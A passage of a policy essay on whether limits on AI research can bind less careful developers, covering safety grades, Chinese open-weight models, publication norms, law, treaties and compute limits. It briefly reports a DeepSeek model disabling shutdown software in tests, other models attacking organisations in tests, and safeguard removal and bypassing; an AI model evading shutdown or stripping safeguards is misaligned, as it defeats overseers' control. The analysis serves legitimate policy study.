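The reply is convincing for the laboratory that already has the method, but weaker for other developers. AISI specialises in testing dangerous models and still misjudged the risk of giving them internet access. A less careful developer that learned the same training method might not test its models as thoroughly. Publishing the method could then lead to more accidents, even if every leading laboratory improved its security.

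### When control of deployment is enough

Deployment controls are most likely to work in place of research limits when a method is useful only to developers with a great deal of computing power. If the few developers that can use it all protect their models' weights, check users and share information about those they ban, publishing the method should add little to misuse by small groups. Deployment controls can also work temporarily while one developer is ahead, as with Mythos Preview, if defenders can make repairs before others catch up.

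Restricting deployment works less well if even one capable developer releases the weights. A lead of a few months would not be enough for misuse that takes years to defend against. Withholding the method might add useful time, unless the developer likely to release the weights would soon have found it independently.

Controlling deployment can't replace careful decisions about publication when the dangerous result is itself information. A company can stop customers from using its model to search for an attack on widely used encryption, but once someone publishes the attack, anyone can use it without the model. The same is true of an inexpensive technique for removing safeguards from open weights, which people can apply on their own computers. In these cases the developer has no service to monitor, so deciding whether to publish matters most.

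Deployment decisions also can't protect against a model that is unsafe to run even inside a laboratory. If better security and testing can't make such a model safe, the remaining option is not to train it. That would restrict research, but in a different way from withholding a method from publication, which would not stop a laboratory that already knows the method.

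## Whether limits can reach less cautious developers

The displacement argument assumes that some developers are less careful than others and that limits do not bind them. People who make this argument often have Chinese companies in mind. Comparisons of safety practices partly support this view, but the worst-rated developers are not all in one country, and one of them is subject to the same laws as the best-rated.

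### Which developers are less careful

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas. Risk assessment covers testing for dangerous abilities. Current harms covers how safely the models behave and matters such as privacy and military use.

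| Developer | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | United States | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D− |
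| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The three failing companies are xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French), and two Chinese companies did better than Meta on current harms. An American law would bind xAI, which a voluntary norm might not, but it would have little control over research at DeepSeek or Mistral.

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, though even a careful company might decline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four companies that did not answer the survey, and all three failing companies are among them. The grades also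 can't be converted into k, the relative risk in the displacement calculation. OpenAI's numerical score was almost five times DeepSeek's, which doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek's work is five times as risky.

Chinese companies publish little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and the count includes no American companies for comparison.

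Some testing in China is also hard for outsiders to use. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, has found serious risks in domestic models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that the institute mostly reports results without naming the models.

Chinese models differ widely in direct tests of their safeguards. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports results from Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. MiniMax's M2 scored 100% for resisting attempts to get round its safeguards, as did Claude 4.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 42%, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 32%. A high score means less for a model with open weights, because users can remove its safeguards.

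In October 2026 a Chinese safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model. The model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek shares such failures with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models have attacked real organisations during tests.

American policy may affect how careful Chinese developers are. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, says leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority. Several people in those conversations argued that American chip controls leave the laboratories with less computing power for safety testing. If so, the controls could slow Chinese AI development but make the resulting systems riskier.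 However, export controls were also these people's main grievance, so they had a reason to stress the harm.

The three top-rated laboratories disclose more than the rest. They probably take more care too, but nobody has measured by how much. A better comparison would have independent testers attack every developer's strongest model in the same way, then record whether the developer fixed the problems they found before launch.

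### Where American companies get open models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

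IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models, and a ban on payments would not stop that use.

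The findings are weak evidence that research limits push work to other developers. Airbnb and DoorDash turned to Chinese models because they wanted weights they could adapt at a low price, which leading American companies had mostly decided not to offer, and not because an American laboratory had withheld a method. The investigation does show that users will readily adopt models from a less open developer's rivals when those models are free and nearly as good. It doesn't show how common this is, since the committees chose companies already known to use Chinese models. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry politically driven.

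According to the chairs' foreword, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. That was five months after the Mythos announcement, in line with the lag AISI had measured. The chairs also say that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

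According to public reports, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using an open-source hacking tool from China powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with other tools, but no American company could have stopped the attack by banning an account.

A careless developer can enable misuse without leading the field. Yusuf Mahmood told the select committee in April that people generally put China's best AI about seven months behind America's. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that what Chinese systems can do matters more than how far behind they are. Their weights are also too widespread to recall. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of China's Qwen models on the hosting site Hugging Face.

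Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open-weight models. Building American models would win back users by releasing more weights, so it could reduce dependence on China but also make powerful models easier to misuse.

### Publication norms

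Norms can spread across borders without a treaty, but they have little influence on a developer that doesn't care what other researchers think. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals about publishing AI research. It says that instead of publishing immediately, researchers can wait until safeguards exist, release work in stages, or announce a release date in advance. They can also hold a result until another group is close to publishing something similar, which limits what they lose if a rival catches up.

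The organisation also describes how such norms could fail. In one scenario, a developer delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. In another, a talented young researcher joins an organisation that does not review risky work, because publishing everything is better for their career. Both cases are hypothetical, but Google DeepMind's stricter rules may have led some researchers to leave.

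Researchers seem to accept prepublication review in principle. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A majority thought research institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. But the survey took place in 2019, when few researchers had a commercial product at stake, and respondents could agree with the principle without giving anything up.

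Practice looks weaker in one of the riskiest areas, AI agents that attack computer systems by themselves. Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* reviews 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose authors built such agents.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 91% |
| That others could misuse the agent | 57% |
| Any advice for defenders, mostly general | 31% |
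| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| Public release of the agent's code | 39% |
| Code withheld or access limited for security reasons | 7% |

In 17% of the papers, the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of those papers mentioned telling the model's developer. The review covers only what the papers report, so some researchers may have done more. Still, most of these researchers evidently saw the danger, and few reported doing anything about it.

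Most of the papers predate the 2026 ethics rules of six leading security conferences. All six may now reject papers that break their rules. USENIX Security has the strictest rules, requiring authors to weigh benefits against harms and to list either their precautions or the risks that remain. But none of the six requires every author to discuss misuse. Rejection also has limited effect when researchers can post papers themselves. Happe and Cito found 19 of their 54 papers outside a standard index of published research, and many papers in the field appear only as preprints.

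A norm like this can make careful academics more careful, but it gives almost no control over companies that never submit their methods to a conference, whether they are in Beijing or San Francisco.

### What national law can restrict

American law protects research papers more strongly than it protects trained models. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that if the government classified AI research as secret, courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

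A general training method would rarely pass that test, because any harm depends on what someone later trains with it, but a working attack on widely used encryption might. The law may therefore allow officials to suppress a few specific results but not general methods.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if courts did protect weights, the government could probably require a licence to release them, as long as developers could challenge a refusal through fair procedures. Bernstein's encryption case left no binding precedent, so protection for software remains unsettled. An agency would also need new powers from Congress, and its rule-making might be too slow for AI. Companies could still keep their own methods secret, and the government could still refuse to fund certain kinds of work.

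Export law has a similar gap. American controls generally do not apply to published information, or to basic and applied research that researchers intend to publish and share. A laboratory might need a licence to explain a controlled technology privately to a foreign engineer, but the engineer can usually read the same information without a licence once the laboratory has published it. This exemption protects open science, but it also means the controls can't keep a published training method from a careless developer abroad.

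*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts how countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact, added intrusion software to the pact's control list in 2013. Security researchers and companies objected that the rules would hinder ordinary work, such as reporting flaws across borders. The United States declined to apply the rules as written, and the participating countries later narrowed them. Happe and colleagues suggest that review boards could instead assess especially dangerous security models before publication.

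The European Union's AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, as well as most research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Once a company offers a model in Europe, the Act applies even if the company is based elsewhere. European regulators can therefore impose duties on DeepSeek or Alibaba when they offer models in Europe, but have almost no control over the methods these companies study in China. In both Europe and America, the law gives governments more control over deployment than over research.

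### A treaty to restrict AI research

A treaty could in principle bind developers that national laws miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. The researchers want to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people until it is safe to do so, possibly for decades. They worry most about losing control of such a system, but think a halt would also reduce misuse.

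The United States and China would lead the coalition. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

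The draft also restricts research, including:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- ways to train such models outside monitored facilities
- better designs and manufacturing processes for AI chips

An international body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research they must forbid. Countries could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would be a hard case, since the same method can improve both a medical tool and a general-purpose model.

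Scher and colleagues agree with part of the displacement argument. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover every country and be enforced with sanctions and, as a last resort, other measures to disrupt a project that breaks the rules. They accept that the political will for this does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead under their proposed treaty, and that governments could abuse the treaty's surveillance powers.

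### Why ideas are harder to verify than chips

Inspectors can count chips. One company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Large data centres also draw a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 AI chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that groups of fewer than 100 could become quite difficult to find.

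A new training method may leave no physical trace except some notes and a few small experiments, so no inspection could prove that a country's scientists had not thought of a forbidden one. The MIRI draft would let anyone own up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and eight would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations that Barnett catalogued. An inspector who found those eight chips would still have to work out what the researchers were trying to learn.

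The draft therefore relies mainly on watching people. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and reward whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Whether this is feasible depends on how many people inspectors need to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred essential to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but acknowledge that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

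AI systems make the counting harder. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance such research much by themselves. Since then, a Claude model has found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without human input. Inspectors would increasingly need to know what models, as well as people, were working on. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to check how someone uses an existing model than to detect the training of a new one.

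Inspections could also spread the methods they are meant to contain, since inspecting research reveals far more than counting chips. Inspectors have to understand forbidden research to recognise it, and some of them would come from rival states.

### Controlling computing power instead

Some of these problems would disappear if a treaty limited only chips and large training runs. Researchers could publish freely, and inspectors would not need to judge ideas or intentions. The limit would bind careless developers as well as careful ones, because both need the same hardware. It would also avoid most of the conflict with free-speech law.

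Scher and colleagues reply that better methods would gradually defeat such a limit. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the number of operations needed after t years is

10^24 / 3^t

for a model that needs 10^24 today. After about 4.2 years it would need only 10^22, and 16 H100s could train it in a week without anyone's approval. A single breakthrough could cut the time further. By one estimate the transformer reduced the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

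Efficiency may improve more slowly on small clusters, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But even if each doubling of efficiency took twice as long, the limit would last only a little over eight years unless governments kept lowering it. Each reduction would bring more small laboratories, and eventually home computers, under inspection.

Controlling computing power therefore looks like the better first step if governments want to reach developers who would ignore a norm. It could give governments several years before they had to decide whether to restrict ideas too. It would do less to prevent misuse of models whose weights anyone can already download, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

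### Whether restraint spreads

Even without a treaty, other developers can choose to copy a careful developer's limits. The first to hold back shows that restraint is possible and gives rivals less reason to fear falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a firm may hold back as long as its rival does. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 also began with a few volunteers, and biologists have persuaded one another to pause some experiments.

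Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue the opposite about military uses of AI. Institutions that refuse such work pay a price, they say, while less scrupulous competitors gain. In their simple model, an institution chooses its level of restraint r, from 0 to 1, to maximise

β(1 − r)R + γr − κr²

where R is its competitors' average restraint, β is the advantage of taking work that others refuse, γ is the gain in reputation from restraint, and κ is the cost of restraint. The best choice is

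r = (γ − βR) / (2κ)

so an institution holds back less when its competitors hold back more. With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), it chooses 0.25 if its competitors show no restraint, but only 0.05 if they average 0.3. The result follows directly from assuming that unrestrained institutions gain more when others hold back. That is plausible for a military contract that only one supplier can win, but less so for a danger that threatens every developer.

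Sahoo and colleagues would give universities, funders and affected communities binding vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI, but would not restrict inquiry or publication. This would protect institutions that refuse against competitors under the same rules, but competitors elsewhere could still undercut them.

Recent events offer little evidence that leading AI companies voluntarily copy each other's limits. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic withheld the comparable Mythos Preview. OpenAI later limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, but it did so at the American government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

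Companies have copied one another's written policies more readily. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks and recently expanded them. But they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached, and the institute thinks many of the commitments are hard to enforce.

Developers may also follow one another in backing away from limits. The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Some cited what competitors might do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time and everyone can verify it. As of July, none had offered to slow or pause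 before the others did.

Chinese developers have shown some signs of restraint. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and DeepSeek's controls have improved. Neither change is known to be a response to an American company's example. Chinese laboratories did follow DeepSeek in releasing weights, but that brought them users and attention, which they could lose by withholding a valuable method.

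A careful developer may have more influence through governments than through rivals. Within months of Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview, American officials were restricting strong models from both Anthropic and OpenAI over similar concerns. Officials might have acted without Anthropic's decision, since they could see what the models could do. American officials had no such power over Z.ai, whose model anyone could download by September.
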